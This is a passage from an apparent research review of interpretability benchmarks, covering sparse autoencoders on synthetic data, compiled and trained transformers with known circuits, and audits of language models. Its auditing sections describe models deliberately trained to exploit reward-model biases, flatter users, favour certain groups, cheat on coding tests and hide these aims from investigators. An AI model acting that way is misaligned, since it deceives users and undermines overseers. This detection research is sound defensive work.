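A rough calculation suggests why. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with it. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes 0.22², or about 5%, of its squared length. Repeating this on the remainder, for 25 steps in total, removes about 70%, compared with only about 20% in 1,536 dimensions. So in a crowded space, a flexible encoder can reconstruct a good deal of a vector from meaningless directions, and reducing the reconstruction error depends less on finding the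 right ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy, and the overall pattern stayed the same. But when they made the strengths of the features vary widely, the standard SAE, which does badly elsewhere, had the best MCC, and they don't know why.

They also trained linear probes on the same activations, using the true firings of the 4,096 most common features as labels, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because each had a threshold tuned for the best F1, while a latent counted as on at any value above zero. Still, the result shows that the activations contain the information in linear form. The best SAE scored well below the probes, even though the data had exactly the structure that SAEs assume.

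At a higher L0, latents miss fewer of the real firings but raise more false alarms, so no single L0 setting fixes both types of error.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues built a test that looks easier in some ways. Their 3,200 features fire independently, with no hierarchy. The SAE has exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. They count a feature as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

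In the first version, every feature fires in 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200. A plain TopK SAE, which keeps the 20 largest activations in every sample, recovered 99.9% of them.

This gap is surprising because BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying the limit to the whole batch instead of to each sample. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. That explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately.

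The 67% is less impressive than it sounds. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the calculation above gives a best cosine similarity of about 0.35, so 20 steps remove more than 90% of the squared length. A linear encoder cannot select directions this well, but a great many wrong dictionaries would evidently reconstruct these activations better than the SAEs did.

In the second version, the firing rates are very unequal, as they seem to be in language models. The most common feature fires about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

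Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. At the firing rates Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE that finds only those can explain much of the variation. The median feature fires about once in 2,200 samples, so missing it barely increases the SAE's reconstruction error, even if it is the feature a researcher most wants to find.

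### Why the two studies rank the designs differently

Matryoshka SAEs were the best at recovering features in one study and among the worst in the other, but the two studies' tests differ in almost every respect.

| | SynthSAEBench | 3,200-feature test, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| True features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Features firing per sample | 34 | 20 |
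| Similarity of a feature to its closest neighbour | 0.15 | about 0.36 |
| Rarest feature fires | once in 2,000 samples | once in 300,000 samples |
| Hierarchy and correlation | yes | no |
| Score | average similarity of matched pairs | share of features above 0.8 |

The difference in scoring alone makes the two studies' percentages incomparable. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had counted recovered features out of all 16,384, an SAE with 4,096 latents could have scored above 25% only by using one latent for several features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the two studies together in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and warn against reading the figures as a common recovery rate.

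The number of dimensions probably matters a great deal. In compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, recovering k active features out of m takes on the order of k × ln(m/k) dimensions. That is about 100 for the smaller test, which has 100 dimensions, and about 210 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768. The constant factor depends on the method, but the smaller test is clearly much closer to the limit.

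The hierarchy may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, which are biased towards learning general features first. That bias gives them no advantage in the smaller test, where no feature is more general than another. TopK, which did best in the smaller test, was also missing from the main comparison on SynthSAEBench.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench itself, and the results cast doubt on this explanation. The "similarity" columns give the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents.

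| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last on the same data where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best, so a difference in data can't explain the different rankings. The scores differ somewhat, since this score doesn't require one-to-one matching, but it is hard to see why that would hurt Matryoshka in particular.

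The most likely remaining cause is how each team trained its SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their 100-dimensional test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted theirs to the benchmark. They changed JumpReLU's starting values and added a training term to Matryoshka to revive latents that had stopped firing, though they note that these dead latents are still a serious problem for Matryoshka SAEs at low L0. If training is the cause, a ranking of SAE designs partly reflects how carefully each one was set up.

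TopK's lead on synthetic data may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues call it an artifact of the simplified setup, because on real activations TopK beat its randomised versions by no more than the other designs beat theirs.

In *Beyond SAEs*, a later study, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) showed how much the outcome depends on the data. They generated independent features in 768 dimensions, with 60 firing per sample, and varied the number of features. When all features fired at the same rate, the average similarity between matched latents and features was as follows.

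| True features | Standard SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| about 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| about 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

TopK's recovery falls from near-perfect to little better than that of random directions, and the old standard design beats it in the harder settings. More unequal firing rates also make recovery worse. Choi and colleagues suggest this sensitivity may explain why some synthetic studies report success and others report failure.

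### Better encoders and higher scores

Choi and colleagues blame part of the failure on the encoder, which must estimate all the activations in a single pass. They kept a trained SAE's directions fixed and searched for the best activations for each sample separately. With about 3,000 features, the correlation between the recovered and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the standard SAE. With 12,000 features and a TopK SAE, it stayed at 0.02 because the directions themselves were wrong, which no encoder can correct.

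The paper's own method, ConSDL, therefore doesn't use an encoder during training either. For each sample, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the best sparse combination of the current directions, then updates the directions. It recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings tested.

This seems to contradict the lesson from Matching Pursuit, that a more flexible encoder fits the overlap between features instead of the features themselves. But ConSDL chooses its latents jointly under a penalty, while Matching Pursuit chooses them greedily, and the features in these tests fired independently and had no hierarchy. SynthSAEBench would be a harder test of ConSDL.

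SynthSAEBench provides some evidence that a little flexibility in the encoder helps but too much hurts. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), Chanin had Claude, Anthropic's language model, try to improve SAEs on the benchmark, running experiments largely on its own. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the probes, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes was to refine the encoder's first guess over a few steps, an idea it took from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. With more than three steps, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well.

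As in the two-feature example, detection was better than recovery of the directions, with an F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.84. Chanin also trained a set of 4,096 directions using the true firings, which made detection perfect by construction, and the MCC still reached only about 0.87.

The reason is that the directions have to make up for the features without latents. Suppose that a parent v₁ has a latent and its child v₂ does not, and that the child fires half the time when the parent does, with the same strength. The latent knows exactly when the parent fires. The direction that minimises the squared error is then the average of what is present at those times, v₁ + 0.5v₂, and its cosine similarity with v₁ is

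1/√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

The true directions would score an MCC of 1, but they would reconstruct the activations less well. Training on reconstruction error therefore moves the SAE away from the true directions here, however good the encoder is. Chanin doubts that an SAE with 4,096 latents could exceed an MCC of 0.87 without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a language model. Chanin suspects that Claude optimised partly for this one synthetic model. His first trials on language models gave mixed results, and the refined encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on synthetic data. A reader of the post who had run a similar experiment reported an F1 of 0.989, above the probes, using a different method that switches off any active latent whose removal would barely affect the reconstruction. Because a benchmark with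 known answers is easy to optimise against, it is useful for trying out ideas but also easy to overfit.

### What the generators assume

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features realistic synthetic data should have, how strongly they should correlate, how deep the hierarchy should go or how much the directions should overlap. The benchmark's overlap of 0.15 is roughly what a billion random features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but the figure of a billion is a guess. They also mention "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that no one has thought to include.

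Korznikov and colleagues leave out correlations and argue that adding them would only make the task harder. That may be true if everything else is held fixed. But SynthSAEBench has both correlations and a hierarchy, and the well-tuned SAEs did much better on it, so more realistic data isn't necessarily harder.

Choi and colleagues trained each SAE several times from different random starting points and measured how well the resulting dictionaries agreed. On synthetic data, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. This finding might help connect synthetic data with real models, because researchers can also measure agreement on a language model. Choi and colleagues used agreement to compare methods on four small language and vision models, where ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, lower than on synthetic data.

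Agreement between runs can't prove that the directions are right, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. If two features always fired together, every run would merge them into the same latent. The synthetic features in Choi and colleagues' experiment fired independently, so this kind of shared error had little chance to show up in the correlation.

Both SynthSAEBench and the test by Korznikov and colleagues also assume that every feature is a single direction. Some features may be shapes. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions and has no single direction for a latent to match. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) built synthetic data from 48 such shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and trained TopK SAEs on it. The SAEs best captured the space that a shape occupies when sparsity was intermediate. At other settings,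 the experimenters could still recover the shape afterwards, but only by looking at groups of latents. A score that matches latents to directions one by one would miss it.

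## Transformers built or trained to contain a known mechanism

Synthetic activations have known features, but no network computes anything with them. To test interpretability methods that are meant to find computations, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. They have made such networks by translating a program directly into weights and by training a network to work the way a program does. With larger language models, they usually train the model to have a secret or a hidden habit, then check whether an investigator can find it. The ground truth is then only a fact about the model's behaviour, and nobody knows which features or circuits produce it.

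### A program translated into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into a transformer's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. Some instructions work on each position of the input separately, as a layer of neurons does. Others average values from several positions, as an attention head does.

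One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It has three lines, shown here with their results for the input "xacx".

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The marks are 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions. The result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

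Each activation vector in the compiled transformer has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. The first layer of neurons writes the mark, and a single attention head then writes the answer. At the third position, the head gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three positions, so the answer is (1 + 0 + 0)/3. The attention layer before these steps and the layer of neurons after them do nothing.

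A method that searches for circuits should therefore return one layer of neurons and one attention head. A probe would be less informative because it could detect "this letter is x" from the input encoding, before the network had computed anything.

### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions, so nothing is in superposition and most of the weights are zero. Each variable also lines up with particular entries of the activation and can be read directly from them. Trained networks are much messier, and a method could do well on compiled models just by exploiting their simpler structure. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

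They also tried to make the compiled models more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix and kept the other weights fixed. The fraction program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

A program for sorting numbers was harder to compress faithfully. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. The compiled model recorded each number's place in the sorted list by switching on one of several entries, while the compressed model used the size of a single entry. The original program therefore no longer described exactly how the compressed model worked, even though training had rewarded matching the compiled model layer by layer.

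### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, dealt with this problem by training on interventions as well as outputs. They take a compiled model as the blueprint for a new transformer, and assign each component of the blueprint to a component of the new network. Training then rewards three things:

1. The network gives the right output.
2. If an assigned component's activation is swapped for its value on another input, the output changes as it would in the blueprint.
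3. If any other component's activation is swapped in the same way, the output stays the same.

In the fraction program, the marks for the input "axxc" are 0, 1, 1, 0. If the network runs on "xacx" but the activation of the component that computes the marks is replaced with its activation on "axxc", the output should change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Making the same replacement in a head that plays no part in the program should leave the output unchanged.

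An earlier training method imposed only the first two requirements. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained that way often used components outside the intended circuit, which made the answer key incomplete. Adding the third requirement largely prevented this.

The collection has 86 models: 85 follow compiled programs for tasks such as removing repeated letters or detecting spam keywords, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The models are small and each does only one task, but their weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than the compiled models' weights do. For the fraction program, the distance between the model's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network (the KL divergence) was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

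The known mechanism may not fully account for a model's behavior, though. In the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues tested most closely, swapping one component outside it at a time had almost no effect. But when they set all the outside components to their average activations at once, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on tasks with a fixed set of answers. On the fraction task, accuracy was zero when they allowed an error of up to 0.05 and 84% when they allowed up to 0.25, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1.

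Gupta and colleagues point out that such a large intervention can itself disrupt a network. Alternatively, the outside components may compensate for one another, so that removing one does no harm but removing all of them does. Training on single swaps would not prevent this, so the researchers swapped random groups of outside components when training the 69 models they added later, to discourage it.

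### Scoring methods that search for circuits

With a known circuit, researchers can check whether a method finds the right connections between components. The usual score is AUROC, here for ranking connections inside the circuit above those outside it. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 models:

- *ACDC* works backwards from the output, swapping the activation on each connection and deleting the connection if the output barely changes.
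- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of all these swaps at once. This is much faster but less accurate.
- *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the two activations or inputs.
- *Subnetwork probing* learns which parts of the network it can switch off. One version switches off whole components, and the other switches off connections.

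ACDC did best overall. The table shows the probability that a random ACDC score beats a random score from each of the other methods, counting a tie as half a win.

| Compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC is clearly better than the first two. Its lead over the last one is statistically significant but tiny. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

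Part of the ranking may come from how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They found that gradients in these networks are very small, perhaps because training continued until every swap test was perfect. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, so they may be at a disadvantage they would not have on an ordinary model.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared newer methods on a network with a known circuit and on ordinary language models. They trained the first network in the style of InterpBench to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a coin to" with the right name. The ordinary models' true circuits are unknown, so the score there is how far the behaviour of the circuit a method finds is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes, and zero is best. The table shows some results for the same kind of sentence.

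| Method | Known circuit: AUROC | GPT-2: distance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swapping each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

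The two kinds of score rank the methods quite differently. Swapping each connection in turn, which measures exactly what EAP only estimates, did best on GPT-2 but worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. With only one known circuit, differences of a few hundredths between the other methods mean little.

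An interpretability method can fail on a small network built or trained to contain a known circuit because the network is odd in some way that ordinary networks are not, so known circuits may not be an easy first test. Lindner and colleagues allowed for this with compiled models, since a method might rely on properties that only real models have. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in these small networks won't give faithful results on a large language model, but a failure needs some explanation before anyone gives up on the method.

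### More circuits, and agents that explain them

Adding to the collection has proved difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the InterpBench procedure to 30 more programs. For 21 of them, the trained network didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left 8 new models.

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each component does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They used the original programs to label each of the 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits with one of five roles and a short description. An agent receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. It inspects a component's activations, proposes a role and tests the proposal with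 an intervention, with up to three attempts.

The best agent at identifying roles used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 79% right. Always answering "mapper", the most common role, would score 44%. The best agent on the overall task used Gemini 3.1 Pro and correctly described what 83% of the circuits do. Descriptions of single components were much worse, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

An agent can often guess the task from the examples without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without telling it how to proceed. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 cases it never loaded the network. The scores for single components are therefore better evidence of interpretability than the score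 for describing the task.

Khan and colleagues then tried the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 7 wrong, although it had given the best descriptions on the known circuits. When a component's activation showed signs of the answer, Gemini often concluded that the component helped to produce it. This is only one circuit, and people had to work out the reference answers, but the result is evidence against ranking agents on small constructed networks alone.

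### The auditing game

Nobody can yet compile a program into a full language model, but researchers can give one an objective that they know and others don't. They do this by *fine-tuning* it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find an aim that had been deliberately trained into a language model. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. The language model learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly, whether or not they were good for the user, and also learned not to reveal this aim. Other teams, who didn't know the aim, then had to find it. Their methods included testing the model's behaviour, using interpretability tools and searching the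 training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The game therefore shows that people can uncover a hidden aim under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence for any particular interpretability tool. Four teams are too few to separate the tools' contributions, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

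### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters the user, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Each behaviour appears in four versions because the training method might affect how easy it is to find. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that has it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess. For half, they used only examples of good evasions, and for the rest they also penalized confessions, using a method called KTO.

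The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and has at most one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. The table gives success rates over all 56 models, with 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
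| Continuing a reply whose opening is fixed, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. The top three tools all work by moving the tested model out of its usual role as an assistant, where it has learned not to reveal the secret, and none of them examines the model's internals. When one model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's messages, it revealed this bias by inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

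The five tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models trained on documents and on evasions only. They made hardly any difference when the models were trained on example conversations instead of documents, and they lowered success by about 4 percentage points on the models trained with KTO. SAEs gave little benefit overall, however the models were trained.

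Tools that read the model's activations did help in some cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation only when someone mentions specific laws. In the version trained on documents and evasions, an agent using chat alone found this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE latents about regulation and government led the agent to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With an *activation oracle*, a tool that describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the tools that only prompt the model, it succeeded in 15 each.

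The scores measure a tool together with the agent using it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE produced latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a useful clue. The agent still asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better investigator might get more out of the same latents, so the low score for SAEs doesn't show that the relevant information was missing.

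### Methods that describe activations in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, an activation v from the model under study is added to the oracle's own activation h near the start of the network:

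h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Rescaling v to the length of h gives the two vectors equal weight, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about a model's instructions or about a text, and in others it predicted the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the training activations came from a fine-tuned model.

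An oracle's correct answer about a text is weak evidence of how the model under study understood that text. Like a powerful probe, the oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as any reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this problem, called *text inversion*, as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate.

Hidden knowledge gives a better test because the answer isn't in the text. In one test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed coded instructions they had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, oracles also matched or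 beat the best method that uses only prompts.

In a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and collected activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. Oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5 were right 35% of the time, but the choice of oracle training made no clear difference for that model.

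It is hard to know what a good score would be here. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, so they had learned the facts, but they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. The facts may not be present in the activations for the name at all. The experimenters have ground truth about the model's behaviour, but not about what the oracle could have read from those activations.

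Oracles also have not learned to express uncertainty, so they often give confident but wrong answers. A user who doesn't already know the secret can't easily tell which answers to believe.

### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

The main objection to all these tests is that a model with a trained-in secret may be unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of random web text. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

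δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Although the web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, δ was often enough to reveal what the fine-tuning was about. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When Minder and colleagues added a multiple of δ to its activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about a method for baking cakes.

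They then gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models included some with false facts, some with secret words and some trained on bad advice. With five prompts to put to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results managed 39% with 50 prompts. For detailed answers, the figures were 30% and 1%. With no prompts, the first agent still got the broad subject right for 82%.

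Minder and colleagues think this is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do better in training by always favouring cakes. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant bias towards the fine-tuning subject had been making those predictions worse.

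Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind in models that had been through ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A method that finds a secret from narrow fine-tuning could therefore miss a trait that a model picked up gradually in ordinary training. This is a serious problem because those are the traits auditors most want to find.

The results from AuditBench are consistent with this worry. The models trained only on documents about their hidden behaviour were the easiest to audit, and the tools that read activations helped most on some of them. But those models also confess more readily, so δ may not be the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may have made their models easier to audit than models with more diffuse problems. They recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways, since nobody knows which training method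 produces models most like future ones.

The most direct remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. Mixing can therefore make the test more realistic while weakening the knowledge that the methods are supposed to find.

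Karvonen and colleagues used this remedy in several tests. Ordinary conversation made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the models with secret words, so the oracle's 21% is less open to the objection than a result from pure fine-tuning would be. Six other models were fine-tuned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, with 50% ordinary conversation mixed in. The oracle and the method based on δ both scored about 2 out of 5 on these models, so they could still identify the subject of the advice. A higher score required detecting that the model had become harmful more generally. Only one of the six had become so, and it is unclear whether any method could have scored higher on the other five.

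## Parts of language where single concepts can be checked

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in ordinary text, but some concepts have definite labels that anyone can check, such as which letter a word starts with, which continent Paris is in, or who receives the book in a simple sentence. Researchers have built tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these facts, and most of these tests use ordinary language models rather than models trained for the purpose. Each test covers only a narrow kind of text, and its labels describe the text or the world rather than the model's internal features.

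### Chemical elements and the word "lead"

In 2024, researchers trained three SAEs, the largest with 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They tested how completely the latents covered categories whose members are easy to list, such as the chemical elements. For each member, they gave the model a short phrase and took the five most active latents on its last token. The model then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For the physicist Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just passed, but the same description with "such as" in place of "especially" did not.

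Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, and those that appear rarely did not. Cities, animals and foods showed the same pattern. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's latents were active, and a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if it appeared at least once in about 12 million tokens. If this match between frequency and the number of active latents holds for larger SAEs, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion active latents. The effect of frequency fits the results on synthetic data, where SAEs mostly recovered the common features.

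The group measured how often an element appears by searching for its name with a space on either side. For "lead", this search also counts the verb and phrases like "lead singer", so the metal seems far more common than it is. The group mostly chose words with few other meanings, so a few such cases would hardly affect the overall pattern.

String matching would do more damage if it were used to label text for scoring latents. Suppose that "lead" appears 1,000 times in a text and means the metal in 50 of them. String matching would label all 1,000 as the metal, so a latent that detects the metal perfectly would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.05, for an F1 score of about 0.10. String matching would also miss every passage that discusses the metal without naming it. Labels computed by a chess program don't have this problem, because "knight on f3" has only one meaning.

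Even with a careful human judge, counting latents reveals little about what the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the group found latents for only about 60% of them. The others may be too rare for an SAE of this size, or several latents may identify them in combination. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

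The group also found recall much harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, they collected about 1,000 examples on which a latent was active and had another model check how well each fitted the description. The examples with strong activations fitted very well. To estimate recall, they would have needed an unbiased sample of all the text about a concept, which is difficult to produce.

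### Errors and addition in program code

Code is a natural place to look for labels that are certain, because a program either adds two numbers or it doesn't. The same group found a latent that was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in three programming languages. It was not active on the same misspelling in English prose, so it doesn't detect typing errors in general, but it did respond to other mistakes in code, such as dividing by zero.

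Another latent was active on the names of functions that perform addition. It was active on a function called "bar" when "bar" added its inputs, but not when "bar" multiplied them. It was even active when "bar" only called another function that added. When the group forced this latent to be active on a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and wrote that the function returns a sum.

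These are good tests of single latents because they vary one thing at a time and include an intervention. But the group chose the latents and wrote the examples by hand, and did not establish how many kinds of coding error the first latent misses.

### A latent for words that start with S

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of words, a property they could label with certainty on thousands of words. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that state the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and then leave the same statement about "dog" unfinished. They recorded the activation at "dog". They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters, then looked for the SAE latent closest in direction to each probe. They did this for all the residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that Google DeepMind had published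 for the model.

No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 had the reverse. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second.

In one SAE on layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", was active instead.

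Latent 1085 also carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by switching off latent 1085 and measuring how far the score for "S" fell relative to the scores for other letters. The effect was far larger than for any other latent. It disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before switching it off, so spelling depended on the latent's small "starts with S" component, not the rest of the latent.

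### Why the specific latent takes over

Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*: a specific latent takes over the direction of a more general one, which then stays inactive. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, much as merging neighbouring squares does in Othello. Suppose the model has a direction v₁ for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction v₂ for the word "short", each with strength 1. An SAE could have one latent for each direction. Both would be active on "short", for a penalty of 2. Or it could have one latent for v₁ and one for the combination of v₁ and v₂. Only the second would then be active on "short", for a penalty of about 1.41.

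On "snake" or "sister", both solutions activate only the latent for v₁, and the penalty is 1. The second solution therefore reconstructs everything equally well with a lower overall penalty.

In Othello, each combination takes up another latent in the dictionary, whereas absorption adds none, because the SAE has a latent for "short" anyway. Absorption requires only a hierarchy in which the specific feature never appears without the general one.

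Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data with four features. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly when they were independent. When one feature appeared only with another, the SAE learned exactly the second solution above, and the two unrelated features were unaffected.

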